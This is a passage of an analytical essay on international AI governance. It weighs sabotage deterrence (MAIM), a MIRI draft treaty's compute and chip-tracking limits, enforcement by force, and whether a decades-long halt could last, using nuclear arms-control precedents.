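An attack on an AI project could start a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, which would make their threats to attack not credible. If American leaders wrongly thought that China was bluffing, they might continue the project until China attacked.

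The RAND commentary warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later added that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because both sides would always be ready to strike first. Peace during the Cold War rested on neither superpower being able to destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first.

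Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that if states would consider attacks anyway, talks and gradual warnings can only help. Mazarr disputes the premise because he expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He also says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model.

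The case for MAIM therefore depends largely on how suddenly an AI lead could become overwhelming. If Mazarr is right, encouraging states to prepare for sabotage creates a danger they would not otherwise face, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja's view implies that ignoring the subject would leave leaders to improvise in a crisis. The threat of sabotage also addresses only part of the problem. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to gain the advantages of AI themselves, as well as to deny them to a rival.

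Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country that intervenes. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

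Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But his second estimate already includes that delay, so his figures imply a 42% chance of a six-month delay and a 25% chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. Lowering each of his three estimates by ten percentage points reduces the final figure to 15%, and raising each by ten increases it to 39%. His numbers are personal judgements, useful mainly for showing where people might disagree.

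### Making an attack less tempting

Some strategists would rather remove the reasons for an attack than threaten one. Guest (2026) suggests the United States could demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Delaney thinks such promises would help a little, but doubts that anything could bind a country that had become far stronger than all the others.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Under this proposal, each would also protect and disperse its AI infrastructure, keep up with the other's progress and prepare its society for accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient. They say their strategy does not aim to restrict the pace of AI.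 Resilience might reduce the risk of war, but it would make AI harder to stop if governments later wanted to.

### An agreed halt

Hendrycks and his co-authors rejected a moratorium. They argued that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and that without verification a treaty would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Barnett and Scher prefer a halt. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing that a halt was necessary. If they used it, the halt would last until researchers were confident development could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades.

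They rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium under a regime of sabotage threats, and both as low under a halt. In either case, they rate the risk of misuse as low and the risk of locking in harmful political conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium. Their low rating for war under a halt probably assumes that most countries comply. If a powerful country refused, the others would have to let it continue or confront it, and the risk of war would be closer to the risk under sabotage threats.

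### What the draft treaty would limit

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind it. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, roughly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, released in 2020. Developers could carry out runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations under supervision.

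Governments would enforce these limits by keeping track of AI chips. Anyone with a group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories to see where new chips went. The treaty would prohibit research that made AI much more capable or made the limits easier to evade. Existing AI services could continue, so many data centres would stay open under supervision. Large unregistered sites would have to register or close.

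The limit of 16 chips makes sense given how long a small group of chips would need to break the training limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen of them would take

10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need only three days. That is 0.05% of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China is 66 times higher. The site would use only around 20 megawatts, so inspectors might have trouble finding every data centre, even if they knew about every fab.

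Monitoring the fabs would gradually reduce this problem, because chips wear out. If a tenth of hidden chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about half would be left after six or seven years and a third after ten. The treaty relies here on the same concentration of chipmaking that led Gwern to think in 2012 that governments could slow progress. It would be weakest at the start, when governments would have to find millions of chips that companies had bought before anyone kept a register.

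### Enforcement by force

The draft treaty would rely first on inspections and sanctions. As a last resort, members could disable or destroy the AI hardware of a country that continued the prohibited work, even if it had never joined. A halt by treaty therefore depends on the threat of sabotage, as MAIM does. But treaty members would agree in advance on which activities are prohibited and would have to obey the same limits themselves, whereas under MAIM each state judges its rivals while continuing its own projects.

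Yudkowsky argued more bluntly for such enforcement in *Time* in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and limit the compute used in any training run, with no exception for their armed forces. They would lower the limit as methods improved and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large data centre for AI, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

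Whether it is reasonable to risk nuclear war to stop an AI project depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. A leader who thought an uncontrolled project had a 50% chance of causing extinction might accept a 5% risk of nuclear war to stop it, but one who put the chance of extinction at 1% would not. If governments that disagreed this much signed the same treaty, a violator could have reason to think they would never enforce it.

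In discussions in 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky had imagined a single actor doing something similar without a treaty. In this thought experiment, the first group to build a powerful AI it could control uses it to destroy all the world's AI chips, so that nobody else can build an uncontrolled one. He meant it to illustrate how drastic an action might have to be, and said it was not what he would recommend.

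In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised plans for a company to disable everyone else's technology. He argued that such a plan would give competitors and foreign governments a strong reason to race the company or interfere with it, and that its own employees might stop trusting its leaders. He preferred that developers show the outside world how dangerous AI could be and leave enforcement to institutions with wider support. His argument resembles the RAND objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which also holds that fear of losing their own projects gives rivals more reason to attack or race faster.

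The thought experiment also leaves out how quickly chips would return. If the fabs survived and their output was unaffected, they would replace all the destroyed chips in about nine months. To prevent this, whoever destroyed the chips would have to control the fabs indefinitely, without the consent of the countries that host them.

### Whether a halt could last for decades

Nuclear arms control is the nearest precedent for keeping a dangerous technology in check over such a long period.

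| Treaty | What it limited | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons | Since 1970 | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Defences against missiles | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violations |
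| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | Reached its end date |

The history of arms control gives some support to the idea that a long halt could work. States that distrusted each other kept agreements for decades, and under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let inspectors check. But three of the four treaties have ended, and a halt might also have to survive many changes of government and perhaps a war between its members. A halt with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. If the yearly chance of collapse were 1%, it would have about a 74% chance.

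The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longest, but one of Gwern's readers objected that it favoured the strongest states. A halt to AI development would restrict the United States and China most. It would also require companies and investors to give up a profitable technology. Nuclear weapons make no profit, so governments could limit them without opposition from customers.

Nuclear arms control could also tolerate some cheating, because a superpower whose rival had secretly kept a few dozen extra missiles would still have had thousands of warheads to retaliate with. In the scenario that Hendrycks and Yudkowsky fear, one secret project could be decisive, so inspectors would have to detect almost every serious violation. People who expect AI to advance gradually can accept less thorough verification, though they also have less reason to want a halt.

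Verification would become harder as methods improve. Whitfill et al.'s central estimate of recent algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year. A halt would slow that progress, but nobody knows by how much. The table shows what different rates would mean for a fixed limit.

| Yearly reduction in the compute needed | Total reduction after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
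| 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 14-fold | 190-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 525-fold | About 276,000-fold | Beyond any plausible limit |

If training efficiency improved 1.3-fold a year, a training run of 10^24 operations in ten years' time would achieve as much as one with about 14 times as many operations today. The treaty's members could lower the limit to compensate, but inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, including some used by ordinary businesses and universities. If efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year, no limit on compute would work for long. A halt lasting decades would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, even though ideas are much harder to count than missiles or data centres.

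Members would also have to decide what to do with the chips they already had. If fabs kept adding to the monitored stock, a country that left the treaty could quickly begin very large training runs, which is the danger described in the overhang argument. Limiting production would reduce that danger but raise the price of computing for everyone who used AI legally. Governments would then face pressure to relax the treaty even if no country had broken it.
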